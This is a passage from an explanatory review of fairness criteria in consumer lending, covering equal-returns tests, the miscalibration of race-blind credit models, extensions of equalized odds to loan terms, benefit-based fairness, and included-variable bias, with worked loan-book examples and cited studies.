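By this test, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men relative to other groups. Comparing average interest rates would not have shown this. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than White borrowers, but this was not enough to cover their higher default rate. Men and women paid almost the same rate, although women were safer borrowers and should have paid less under this test.

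The amounts are modest. On a three-year loan of $9,400, an interest rate 0.8 points higher costs the borrower about $140 in total.

IRR also does not depend on loan size. A lender could halve every loan to women and earn the same percentage return, as long as the smaller loans did not change how many women repaid. Comparing returns can therefore reveal unequal prices but not unequal loan amounts. VivaCred, a Brazilian lender, gave women slightly smaller loans than it gave similar men. Everyone paid the same rate, and the lender lost less on loans to women. A comparison of returns would have shown that loans to women were more profitable, but not that they were smaller.

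### Risk aversion and shopping

A lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers because a more predictable loan is worth more to it. This platform does so by setting a target return for each loan that rises with the share of the loan it expects to lose. If Black borrowers and men were safer than others, their lower returns could simply reflect lower targets.

Coots and colleagues found the opposite. Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest target returns, and the platform lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Risk aversion should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable.

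Black borrowers and men may also shop around more and accept only good offers, so the loans they take are the ones least profitable to the platform. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 and estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they originally requested. They predicted each loan's return from its amount, its APR and the applicant's estimated risk. In these estimates, loans to Black borrowers and men still earned less.

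The prediction is based on borrowers who accepted their loans, who may differ from those who declined. It also applies a relationship estimated from the 2019 loans to a period when the average APR on accepted loans was 25.4%, up from 19.6%. Acceptance rates provide a simpler check. Black applicants accepted offers 16.4% of the time and White applicants 13.4%, which is not what one would expect if Black applicants were choosier. But men accepted less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), so shopping around remains a somewhat more plausible explanation for the gender gap.

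If the platform had charged women more because they were less likely to look elsewhere, that would also have produced higher returns. Coots and colleagues consider this one of the practices the test should detect, not an innocent explanation.

### How a blind model misjudges risk

The researchers' preferred explanation is miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates differ from actual ones within a group. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same covariates, without race or gender. Its predicted default rates were accurate for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but much too low for Black borrowers. They were accurate for men and slightly too high for women.

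A model can make such errors even if it is built correctly. Suppose 90 White and 10 Black borrowers have identical financial records, but the chance of default is 10% for the White borrowers and 14% for the Black borrowers. If the model doesn't use race, its best prediction for every borrower is the average, 10.4%. That is 0.4 points too high for the White borrowers and 3.6 points too low for the Black borrowers. The error is larger for the Black borrowers because the smaller group has less effect on the average.

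People with the same record may differ in risk because the record omits something important. Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers have relatives or friends who can help them through a bad month, while others with the same income do not. They offer this as one possibility among many and do not identify the cause.

Because their model was only a substitute, they also looked for signs of the same errors in the platform's own prices. The platform's APR should rise with its estimate of risk, so borrowers with the same APR should default at about the same rate regardless of group. But Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers with the same APR, and women slightly less often than men. This check uses no reconstructed scores, and a regulator could repeat it with data lenders already have.

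### Adding race and gender to the model

The researchers then trained a second model that could use race and gender. Its predictions matched actual default rates in every group, but overall accuracy barely changed. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model gave the defaulter the higher risk 66.5% of the time and the second model 66.7%. A lender that judged the models only by this measure would have had little reason to notice the blind model's miscalibration.

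Coots and colleagues simulated what would happen if the platform adopted the second model.

| Applicants | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average APR (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | about −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 | little change |
| Men | about −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | about +1.5 | little change |

Under equal returns, women would benefit mainly from more approvals. Their average APR would hardly change, perhaps because the newly approved women would be riskier than existing borrowers and pull the average up. Black applicants would face more refusals and higher prices. US law would not let a lender use such a model, and the researchers offer the simulation only as an illustration.

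Two ideas of equal treatment conflict here. The blind model gives people with the same record the same price, so it satisfies conditional parity and has no direct treatment disparity. But it charges some groups more than others for the same risk. The second model charges the same price for the same risk, and to do so it must charge a Black borrower more than a White borrower with an identical record. A lender could satisfy both ideas only by finding new covariates that explain the difference in risk. Coots and colleagues doubt this would be easy, since nobody knows what those covariates are.

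Equal returns can also conflict with equalized odds. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within four years, compared with 47% of White people. By this measure, the scores were too favourable to Black borrowers. But gaps in credit scores remained when the researchers compared people with the same later payment outcome, which is the comparison equalized odds uses. Under that comparison, scores were too low for Black people who went on to pay on time.

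Correcting the first problem would probably worsen the second. Bakker and colleagues estimate that scores that took race into account would widen the average gap between Black and White people from 100 points to about 130. More Black applicants who would have repaid would then fall below a lender's cut-off.

### Inferred groups and a single lender

The audit's figures by race and gender depend on guesses about who belongs to which group. Wrong guesses can make the groups look more alike than they are, and Coots and colleagues note that the true gaps may be larger than those they report. Their results were similar when they assigned each borrower to the single most likely group.

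Bakker and colleagues provide evidence of this blurring. VantageScore, a company that produces credit scores, had used the racial make-up of ZIP codes to argue that its score predicted default equally well for all races. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, then found a clear racial gap when they used each person's own recorded race. A method that relies partly on addresses may also make a different error, attributing to race some differences that come from neighbourhoods.

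The audit covers one lender, and other lenders may make different mistakes. Bakker and colleagues' data suggest that the result for Black borrowers is common, since many lenders rely on credit scores with the same weakness. But they note that *How Costly is Noise?* found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants. The evidence for women is more limited. Coots and colleagues cite a study of subprime borrowers in which credit scores also overestimated women's risk, and Alesina and colleagues found that Italian women paid more for overdrafts without being riskier.

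Borrowers who took out three-year loans in 2019 were still repaying them when the Covid-19 pandemic began. If the pandemic hurt some groups' incomes more than others', returns could have differed between groups even if the platform had priced every loan correctly on the information it had in 2019.

### Applicants the lender refused

Coots and colleagues accept that their test cannot show whether a lender turned people away unfairly. The profit comparison in the example of the 400 refusals has the same limitation.

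*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applies Becker's test to loan approvals. It studies a British lender of high-cost loans that assigned new applicants to loan examiners in rotation. Some examiners approved more applicants than others, so the decision for some applicants, called marginal applicants, depended on which examiner they got. Because the rotation gave lenient and strict examiners similar applicants, the extra profit from the lenient examiners' additional loans shows how profitable the marginal applicants were. The examiners could only accept or refuse applicants, so they could not offset a strict decision with different terms.

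Marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-run profit than marginal applicants born in the UK. Marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones, and profit did not differ significantly between men and women. The examiners had therefore been too strict with immigrants and older people. Simple comparisons of borrowers that did not use the rotation suggested much smaller gaps.

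Dobbie and colleagues attribute this to the examiners' incentives and find little sign of prejudice. The lender judged its examiners by short-term defaults. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early, even when they were profitable in the long run. Unequal profits can therefore be evidence that a group faced a stricter standard without being evidence of prejudice.

An automated platform has no examiners to compare, but it could get similar evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and recording what they repay.

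### When a high price causes the default

The equal-returns test takes each borrower's risk as given, although harsher terms can themselves cause default.

The safe borrowers whom the lender mistook for risky ones and charged 10.2% may default more often because of the higher payments. If their default rate rises from 2% to the 6% that the lender predicted, the lender's return on their loans falls from 8.8% to 6%, the same as on its other loans, and its model appears perfectly calibrated. An auditor would find nothing wrong, although these borrowers paid too much and some defaulted because of it.

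*On the Economics of Discrimination in Credit Markets* (Han, 2001) builds this effect into a model in which lenders choose loan size and interest rate as well as whom to accept. A prejudiced lender gives minority borrowers smaller loans at higher rates than equally creditworthy majority borrowers, and the minority borrowers then default more often. This is the opposite of the lower minority default rate that Becker's critics and defenders were arguing about. Higher expected returns on loans to comparable minority borrowers would still be proof of prejudice in Han's model. Equal returns are weaker evidence that prices were fair, because an overcharge can cause enough defaults to eliminate the extra profit.

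## The view that fairness rules should cover what borrowers receive

Equalized odds covers only the approval decision. Some researchers would extend the same test to the loan terms, while others would compare what each group gains from the lender's decisions.

### Equalized odds with the terms included

Hardt and colleagues concentrated on yes/no decisions, but their definition also covers continuous scores, so it extends easily to loan amounts and interest rates. The stricter rule mentioned earlier, which treats the terms Z as part of the decision, requires

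P(Ŷ = 1, Z in B | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1, Z in B | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

B is any set of loan terms, such as "at least $20,000 at 10% or less", and the equation must hold for every such set. If B contains every possible loan, the equation reduces to ordinary equalized odds.

The lender in the earlier loan book fails this version. Its approved borrowers in groups A and B had the same mix of repayers and defaulters, so the groups' average terms would match if the terms were independent of group within each outcome. But group B's loans were smaller and more expensive. The lender could comply by improving B's terms, worsening A's, or both.

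Risk-based prices can fail too. In the earlier pricing example, low-risk borrowers pay 7.3% and high-risk borrowers 10.2%, whatever their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers who are low-risk | 80% | 50% |
| Average rate among those who repay | 7.90% | 8.75% |
| Average rate among those who default | 8.58% | 9.50% |

This lender charges the same rate for the same risk, but it fails the rule because group B has more high-risk borrowers, most of whom repay. If the lender cannot use group membership, it can comply only by ignoring risk when it sets rates. With groups of equal size, it would have to charge everyone about 8.3% to keep earning 6%. Low-risk borrowers would pay about one percentage point more, and high-risk borrowers about two points less.

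*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) gives a rough idea of how restricting risk-based rates might affect fairness and social welfare. In its simulated consumer credit market, a blunt restriction raised the fairness score from 0.660 to 0.712 but cut social welfare by about 5%. A regulator that learned by trial and error to adapt its rules to the market raised the score to 0.767 and increased welfare by 15%. These figures depend on how the simulation models borrowers and lenders.

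Continuous terms also make equalized odds harder to satisfy and to check. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that when both the outcome and the prediction are continuous, a rule without randomness satisfies equalized odds only if a quantity calculated from the data and the rule is equal across groups for every combination of outcome and prediction. A lender making yes/no decisions can use a random draw for applicants near the cut-off, but using one to set interest rates would mean charging identical borrowers different prices. Checking is harder because, as *Comparative Separation* (2026) notes, existing measures for continuous predictions rely on additional models to estimate probabilities, and those models can introduce errors.

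### Accurate prices that fail the test

One attraction of equalized odds is that a perfect prediction always satisfies it. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) argues that this reasoning suits yes/no predictions but is weaker for continuous ones. An interest rate reflects a chance of default, and a lender who knows that borrowers have exactly a 6% chance of default still does not know which of them will default.

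Insurance researchers have studied this problem more closely, because an insurer's main decision is a price. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical insurer that knows two ordinary facts about each customer. The first determines the customer's expected claim, and the second affects only how widely claims vary. A protected trait is correlated with both facts but adds no information about claims once the insurer knows them. The insurer charges each customer the expected claim.

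Lindholm and colleagues regard this price as uncontroversial, but it fails equalized odds, demographic parity, and sufficiency, which requires customers who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims whatever their group. These failures depend on who the insurer's customers are. A rival insurer whose customers showed no correlation between the trait and the first fact could use that fact and still satisfy demographic parity. Lindholm and colleagues therefore question whether criteria designed for yes/no outcomes should be applied unchanged to continuous ones.

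*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) seems to contradict them by holding that perfect individual premiums would satisfy equalized odds. Both claims can be true if they compare different people. A perfect premium is the same for everyone with the same true risk, but people with the same outcome may have had different risks. Nobody observes true risk, and the work states that this version of the criterion cannot be measured in practice. It recommends sufficiency as a minimum requirement instead.

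*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) also favours sufficiency and points to a weaker version that insurers can test, which requires that customers who pay the same premium receive the same payout on average. The price in Lindholm and colleagues' example meets this requirement. The test resembles Coots and colleagues' comparison of default rates among borrowers with the same APR. Attempts to extend equalized odds to prices have thus led some researchers back towards the equal-returns view.

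### Equal happiness across groups

Pichler and colleagues leave the terms alone and constrain what people get from the decision. They define a "happiness" function, η(Ŷ, X, Y, S), which takes the decision, the applicant's features, the outcome label and the group, and returns a number. In lending, it might be the loan amount for approved applicants and zero for everyone else. A model is fair if average happiness differs between the groups by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε:

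|E[η | S = 0] − E[η | S = 1]| ≤ ε.

Their method adjusts the decisions of an existing model. Each adjusted decision depends only on the original decision and the applicant's group, so with two groups and a yes/no decision, the rule consists of four probabilities. Each group has two, the chance of keeping an approval and the chance of approving someone the model rejected. Expected accuracy and average happiness are both weighted sums of these probabilities. This holds even when the happiness function is complicated, because its averages enter only as fixed weights. Finding the most accurate fair rule is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

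Suppose a model is right about 80% of the applicants it approves and 80% of those it rejects, and happiness is the amount borrowed.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Amount each requests | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Approved by the original model | 50 | 50 |
| Average funding per applicant | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Approved by the adjusted rule | 50 | 25 |
| Average funding per applicant | $5,000 | $5,000 |
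| Average loan among approved borrowers | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The best rule withdraws half of group 1's approvals at random, which lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. Approving everyone in group 0 instead would reverse 50 decisions rather than 25. The best rule makes average funding equal, but approved borrowers in group 1 still receive twice as much as those in group 0. The method changes who gets a loan but not the terms of any loan, as in the earlier synthetic example with the $25,384 gap.

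Equalized odds is a special case that uses four happiness scores, one for each combination of outcome and decision. If a combination applies to an applicant, their score for it is 1 divided by the share of their group with that outcome. Otherwise, their score is 0. In the loan book, 80% of each group would repay, so each approved applicant who would repay scores 1.25 for that combination. With 720 such applicants among 1,000, the average score is 0.9, which is the true positive rate. Requiring all four average scores to be equal across groups is the same as requiring equal error rates.

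Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a finite list of decisions, so it cannot set a continuous interest rate. It could in principle choose among a few options, such as no loan, a small loan or a large one. But the method measures accuracy against a correct label for each applicant, and if that label came from the lender's past choices, an accurate model would reproduce those choices. The method also needs a lot of data. For a yes/no decision with scores between 0 and 1, their formula requires 10,596 records from each group to keep its estimates within 0.02 with 99% confidence.

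### A version that chooses the loan

An older proposal comes closer to setting loan terms. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) models a profit-maximising bank that a regulator requires to give each group the same average benefit. One of its measures extends equal opportunity by counting the money lent to people who would repay, relative to the average amount their group needs. If everyone in group A of the loan book had needed $20,000 and everyone in group B $17,000, and each approved borrower had received the amount they needed, the lender would pass. Unlike the direct extension of equalized odds, this measure allows for different needs.

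They also sketch how the bank would choose among loans with different durations and interest rates. It would give each applicant the loan with the highest value of r − λu, where r is the bank's profit, u is the borrower's assumed benefit and λ is a number set separately for each group. For the disadvantaged group λ is zero or negative, so a greater benefit can make a loan more attractive to the bank. Suppose a small loan earns the bank $500 and benefits the borrower by $1,000, while a large one earns $450 and benefits her by $2,000. With λ = −0.1, the bank would choose the large loan, which has a value of 650 compared with 600 for the small one. With λ = 0.1 in the other group, it would choose the small loan, which has a value of 400 compared with 250 for the large one.

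### Terms that follow the expected gain

Equal average benefit may be the wrong aim if some people would gain more than others. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, propose that treatment should depend on a person's expected gain from it. They define the benefit, Δ, as the chance of a good outcome with treatment minus the chance without it, given the person's record. Benefit fairness requires people with the same benefit to have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group:

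P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, S = 0) = P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, S = 1) for every δ,

where D = 1 means treatment. A decision maker with a limited budget treats the people with the largest benefit first and draws lots at the margin, with the same odds for each group. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other rule within the budget achieves better expected outcomes.

Their main example is cancer surgery, which helps severely ill patients most and helps men and women the same amount if they are equally ill. Surgeons who can treat half the patients operate on 75% of men and 25% of women, because the men are more severely ill. This satisfies benefit fairness. But the women are less ill because regular screening catches their cancer earlier, and the clinicians may think it unfair that this reduces the women's access to surgery. They can calculate each woman's benefit as if her illness had progressed as far as a comparable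 man's, which equalizes the treatment rates, or they can limit the gap to 20 percentage points by using a lower cut-off for women.

Plecko and Bareinboim reject an alternative, similar to equalized odds, that compares treatment rates only among patients whom surgery would save. The surgeons fail this standard because they operate on seven-eighths of such men and half of such women. But nobody can identify these patients, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without surgery. Even unlimited data would not solve this problem without a further assumption, such as that surgery never makes anyone worse off.

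They leave continuous decisions to future work, and covering loan terms would require several additions. A single benefit figure is not enough, because the gain depends on the loan's size and price. Suppose a lender has $30,000 for two borrowers and knows how much each additional $10,000 would raise each borrower's yearly income.

| | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
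| Baker | +$2,000 | +$500 | −$300 |
| Taxi driver | +$1,500 | +$1,200 | +$100 |

The baker gains more from a first loan, but total income rises most if she gets $10,000 and the driver gets $20,000. Benefit fairness for loan terms would therefore compare people whose gains match at every loan size, and ideally at every interest rate too.

Estimating those gains requires evidence about the effects of different loan terms. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) sets out a method for choosing fairly among several treatments, but its estimates are causal only if treatment was randomized or the data include every relevant confounder. In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) used data from a microfinance lender that had randomized its interest rates. They estimated that personalized rates would bring in more revenue than the best single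 rate, and that more women and low-income people would borrow, but fewer higher-income people. These estimates do not show how much borrowers gain from a loan.

Repayment cannot measure that gain, because someone without a loan has nothing to repay. A lender would need data on later income, business profits or financial distress, which ordinary loan records do not contain. It would also need a reason to value the gain. A hospital wants its patients to survive, but a lender that maximises profit will give the driver the larger loan only if that loan is profitable or a regulator requires it.

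### What counts as a benefit

A larger loan can leave a borrower worse off. Suppose she gains $1,000 from a loan if she repays it and loses $3,000 if she defaults. She should then want the loan only if her chance of repaying is above 75%. A rule that counts every approved dollar as a gain would reward a lender for lending to people whose chance of repaying is lower than that.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, reply that ordinary criteria already rest on unstated assumptions about benefit. Equal opportunity in lending rests on the assumptions that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. Baumann and colleagues want decision makers to state what each outcome is worth, including negative values for harm.

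Stating those values is difficult, as Pichler and colleagues' test on a loan approval dataset shows. They defined happiness as the borrower's expected return minus the interest. Returns ranged from 2% for a car to 12% for education, with small bonuses for qualifications and steady work, so the maximum return was 16%. Applicants with credit scores below 600 paid 18% interest, so approval always counted as a harm to them. The formula also multiplied the interest, but not the return, by the loan's duration, so a long enough loan would count as a harm to anyone.

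Harsh terms can also change who counts as qualified. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, treat someone as qualified if some available decision would be good enough for both that person and the decision maker. A borrower who defaults at 15% interest but would have repaid at 10% remains qualified, as long as the 10% loan would be acceptable to the lender. Under equal opportunity, overcharging her would remove her from the group the rule protects.

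Borrowers' preferences differ too, and a regulator that misjudges them can harm the people it means to help. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which everyone values a loan equally, and the second of two groups is worse off because the bank lends to one-third of its members and two-thirds of the first group's. But the bank approves everyone in the second group who would repay, and only six-sevenths of those in the first group who would. A regulator that imposes equal opportunity would therefore treat the first group as disadvantaged. The bank's cheapest way to comply is to reject some good applicants in the second group, which lowers the share of that group with loans from 33% to 29%.

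They also show that if the regulator correctly identifies which group is worse off, the bank's most profitable way of complying will not reduce that group's welfare, even if the regulator's knowledge is inexact. The regulator can be sure it has the right group if its estimates of benefit are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth and one group's estimated welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's.

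A borrower's benefit may also depend on other lenders. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) measures this benefit by the number of offers a person receives. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the applicants in each group who would repay. If they approve the same people in one group and different people in the other, half of those applicants in the first group get an offer and all of them in the second do, even though each lender satisfies equal opportunity.

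### Equal averages and unequal individuals

Closing a gap can make one group worse off without helping the other, as when the adjusted rule withdrew 25 loans from group 1. Philosophers raise this as the levelling-down objection. Baumann and colleagues answer that, instead of requiring equality, a fairness rule could maximise the benefit of the worse-off group, give that group's benefit extra weight, or guarantee every group a minimum. None of these aims would give the lender a reason to withdraw the 25 loans.

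Equal averages can also hide arbitrary treatment within a group. Even if all borrowers had identical records, a lender could give $20,000 to everyone in group A, but $5,000 to half of group B and $35,000 to the other half, and the averages would match. Pichler and colleagues accept that their measure does not capture such differences between individuals.

One remedy, which Baumann and colleagues' framework allows, is to compare benefits only among people with an equal claim to them. If people with the same financial record have an equal claim, this rule comes close to conditional parity. Kallus and Zhou likewise prefer to compare prices conditionally for lending and insurance, where costs differ between customers, and overall for ordinary consumer goods. But this remedy still compares averages, so it would not detect the lender that splits group B in two. Detecting that lender would require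 a rule that everyone with the same record gets the same terms.

The adjustments proposed by Pichler and colleagues and by Ben-Porat and colleagues also treat applicants differently by group, which US lending law generally forbids. A lender could try to equalize average prices without using group membership, but Kallus and Zhou show that a revenue-maximizing seller in their model earns less when it ignores group membership than when it uses it. They also found a special case in which some customers in both groups would pay more under the group-blind prices.

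## Where the views part: which covariates may explain a gap

People who agree on every figure in a lender's records can still disagree about whether its loans are fair, because they disagree about which differences between borrowers count as explanations for unequal loans. In the loan book that passed equalized odds, 720 of the approved borrowers in each group repaid. Group A's borrowers received $20,000 on average and group B's received $17,000. Suppose the lender also recorded whether each of these borrowers had a high or low income.

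| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 480 | 240 |
| Their average loan | $22,000 | $21,000 |
| Low earners | 240 | 480 |
| Their average loan | $16,000 | $15,000 |
| Average loan overall | $20,000 | $17,000 |

At either income, group B's borrowers receive $1,000 less than group A's. The other $2,000 of the $3,000 gap comes from the mix of incomes. If two-thirds of group B had been high earners, as in group A, and the loans at each income had stayed the same, group B's average loan would have been $2,000 higher, at $19,000.

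### Five tests of the same loans

Suppose that the loans last one year, every borrower is charged their group's average interest rate, and defaulters repay nothing. Suppose too that the 40 defaulters in each group borrowed as much on average as the repayers. For every dollar lent, the lender then gets back 720/760 × $1.10, or about $1.042, from group A and 720/760 × $1.12, or about $1.061, from group B.

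| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional parity | Do people with the same income get the same loan? | No, group B gets $1,000 less |
| Direct treatment disparity (DTD) | What would group B have received as members of group A, with their actual incomes? | $1,000 more |
| Total treatment disparity (TTD) | What would they have received if their incomes had changed as well? | $3,000 more |
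| Equal terms for equal outcomes | Do people who repay get the same loans in both groups? | No, group B gets $3,000 less |
| Equal returns | Does the lender earn the same on both groups? | No, it earns 4.2% on A and 6.1% on B |

Some of these results match only because the example is simple. Conditional parity and DTD give the same figure because income is the only covariate. TTD equals the whole gap only if group membership caused the whole difference in incomes. If half of that difference arose because group B happened to be younger, TTD would fall to $2,000, while the gap among people who repay would still be $3,000.

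The remedy also depends on the test. Adding $1,000 to every loan in group B would satisfy conditional parity and reduce DTD to zero, but leave a TTD of $2,000 and a return of 6.1%. Cutting group B's interest rate to 10% would equalize returns without changing the size of any loan.

Most of the disagreement over loan size concerns the $2,000 of the $3,000 gap that is associated with income. People who accept income as an explanation will object only to the remaining $1,000, while those who reject it will object to the full $3,000.

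### When a missing covariate creates a gap

An analyst without the income data would see only the $3,000 gap and might attribute all of it to the lender's treatment of group B. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Its size is the effect of income on the loan multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares of high earners. High earners receive $6,000 more than low earners and make up two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B, so the bias is $6,000 × (2/3 − 1/3), or $2,000.

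Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider an applicant's payment history when the researcher has no record of it. If payment history differs by race, comparing the officers' decisions across racial groups can suggest discrimination where there is none. They consider such omissions typical, since researchers can rarely measure everything that affects a decision. Coots and colleagues point out that online lenders' models often use thousands of proprietary covariates. This can make the problem worse.

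A missing covariate can also hide a disparity, for example if group B's borrowers have better payment histories than group A's at the same income.

### When a control hides a gap

Adding covariates can introduce the opposite error. Suppose the lender gives some customers "preferred" status and lends them $2,000 more than others with the same income.

| | Preferred | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| High earner's loan | $22,500 | $20,500 |
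| Low earner's loan | $16,500 | $14,500 |
| Share of group A, at each income | 75% | 25% |
| Share of group B, at each income | 25% | 75% |

These figures produce the average loans in the first table. But the $1,000 gap disappears if an analyst compares people with the same income and status. If the analyst treats status as a covariate, the lender satisfies conditional parity and its DTD is zero.

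Whether that is a good explanation depends on how customers get the status. Perhaps the lender gives it to anyone with an account at one of its branches, and it has opened few branches where group B lives. If having an account doesn't predict repayment, controlling for status hides a disparity that the lender's policy created. If the lender can see from the account how a customer manages money, and this predicts repayment, the control is easier to defend.

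The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem included-variable bias. His example comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The diploma had little to do with job performance, and far fewer Black employees had one. Comparing only employees with the same education would have shrunk or eliminated the racial gap, even though the diploma rule was the practice in dispute.

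*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a supplement to the later version of the research by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, contains a worked example. In their model, only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance of promotion rises with experience from zero to one. If 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, the employer promotes 35% of White employees and 15% of Black employees. Comparing employees with the same experience leaves the full gap of 20 percentage points, but also matching them on education removes it.

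Redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, is the lending equivalent. An analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would find that lenders treated Black and White applicants alike, because the lenders discriminated by choosing which neighbourhoods to refuse.

Conditional parity can become less informative when the auditor has better data. If the auditor controls for every input, an automated lender that never uses race or gender always passes, as Coots and colleagues note, even if its model badly misjudges a group's risk. The result for such a lender depends entirely on which inputs the auditor leaves out.

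The variables that lead a credit model to treat men and women differently can be hard to spot. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, looked for them by testing models on data about retail borrowers. Some were strongly correlated with gender or default, but others were only weakly correlated with either, so an auditor who removed only the obvious proxies for gender might miss them. Giving every applicant the same value for just one of the variables responsible could be enough for a model to pass the fairness test, with little loss of accuracy.

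### Comparing borrowers with the same risk

As a compromise, Ayres proposed including a doubtful covariate but limiting how much it can explain. The lender in the example lends high earners $6,000 more, but suppose a high income justifies only $3,000 more. The difference in income mix would then explain $1,000 of the gap between the groups, leaving $2,000 unexplained.

Jung and colleagues let a covariate explain a disparity only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision maker cares about. They estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including group membership, and then compare decisions about people with the same estimated risk, with no other controls. They also check how far errors in the risk estimates could change the result.

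They tested the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Before any adjustment, officers' odds of frisking Black and Hispanic pedestrians were about 1.7 times their odds of frisking White pedestrians. Controlling for everything recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Controlling only for the estimated chance that the person had a weapon gave a ratio substantially above 1.2. The study shows how much the choice of controls can matter, but it concerns yes/no decisions by police officers and provides no evidence about lenders.

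Applying the method to the loan book would require an estimate of how income affects default. If low earners were no riskier than high earners, risk could not explain any of the $3,000. If they were riskier, risk could explain some or all of the $2,000. Group B has twice as many low earners as group A and the same default rate, which may mean that low earners are just as safe or that smaller loans kept them from defaulting.

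Controlling for risk alone is also not enough when comparing loan amounts, because borrowers want different sums for reasons unrelated to default. An analyst could also control for the amount requested, but Jung and colleagues warn that adding factors other than risk can bring back included-variable bias. Agier and Szafarz raised the same concern about women's requests at VivaCred.

This approach also differs from equalized odds, which compares people who had the same eventual outcome. Jung and colleagues argue that a decision maker can act only on risk as it appears beforehand, and that comparing people by outcome suffers from inframarginality. This is why risk-based prices failed the extended version of equalized odds in the earlier example.

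### When income reflects earlier discrimination

Even if income predicts repayment perfectly, employers may have paid group B less for the same work. The lender's rule would then carry that unfairness into its loans. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economics literature, describes how Bohren, Hull and Imas distinguish direct discrimination at one stage from systemic discrimination, which accumulates across stages. In their hiring example, women and men are treated equally at the second stage, but the whole process still disadvantages women because of what happened earlier.

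Systemic discrimination is total discrimination minus direct discrimination. If discrimination explained the whole income difference in the loan book, $1,000 of the gap would be direct and $2,000 systemic. A lender could fairly say that it did not set anyone's wages and would take on more risk by ignoring them. The amount of systemic discrimination is a factual matter, but it does not determine whether the lender, the employers or the government should pay to correct it.

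### Why direct and indirect effects may be impossible to separate

Dividing a gap this way is easy in an invented loan book and much harder in real data. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, examines the problem for mortgage refusals. Let R(s, x) be 1 if the lender would refuse an applicant with group s and finances x, and 0 if not. As before, X(s) is the applicant's finances in group s, with s = 1 for Black applicants and s = 0 for White applicants. The "natural" effects split the gap in the same way as Kanubala and colleagues' 2024 definition:

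- direct: E[R(1, X(0)) − R(0, X(0))]
- indirect: E[R(1, X(1)) − R(1, X(0))].

Both contain R(1, X(0)), the decision about a Black applicant with the finances she would have had if she were White. No lender has made that decision, so an analyst has to estimate it from other applicants. This works only if no unrecorded factor affects both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision.

Inherited wealth could easily be such a factor. It reduces a person's need to borrow, and it may also reassure the lender in ways the data do not show. If applicants with low debts are refused less often, the reason could be their debts or their wealth. Both explanations fit the same records but imply different splits between direct and indirect effects, so even an unlimited number of applications would not show which split is right. Researchers call such effects not identifiable.

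Rajamanickam instead estimates "interventional" effects, which concern groups rather than individuals. The direct effect is E[R(1, X\*) − R(0, X\*)], where X\* is drawn at random from the finances of White applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The indirect effect keeps s = 1 and changes the draw from White applicants' finances to Black applicants' finances. In the loan book, the direct effect is $1,000, the difference between the two groups' loans under group A's income mix. The indirect effect is $2,000, the difference from changing the income mix while keeping group B's loan amounts. This calculation does not require knowing what a particular borrower would have earned in the other group.

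The data cover 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of White applicants. Rajamanickam fitted a model to a sample of 30,000 applications and estimated a total effect of 7.9 percentage points.

| Part of the gap in refusals | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
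| Indirect, through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

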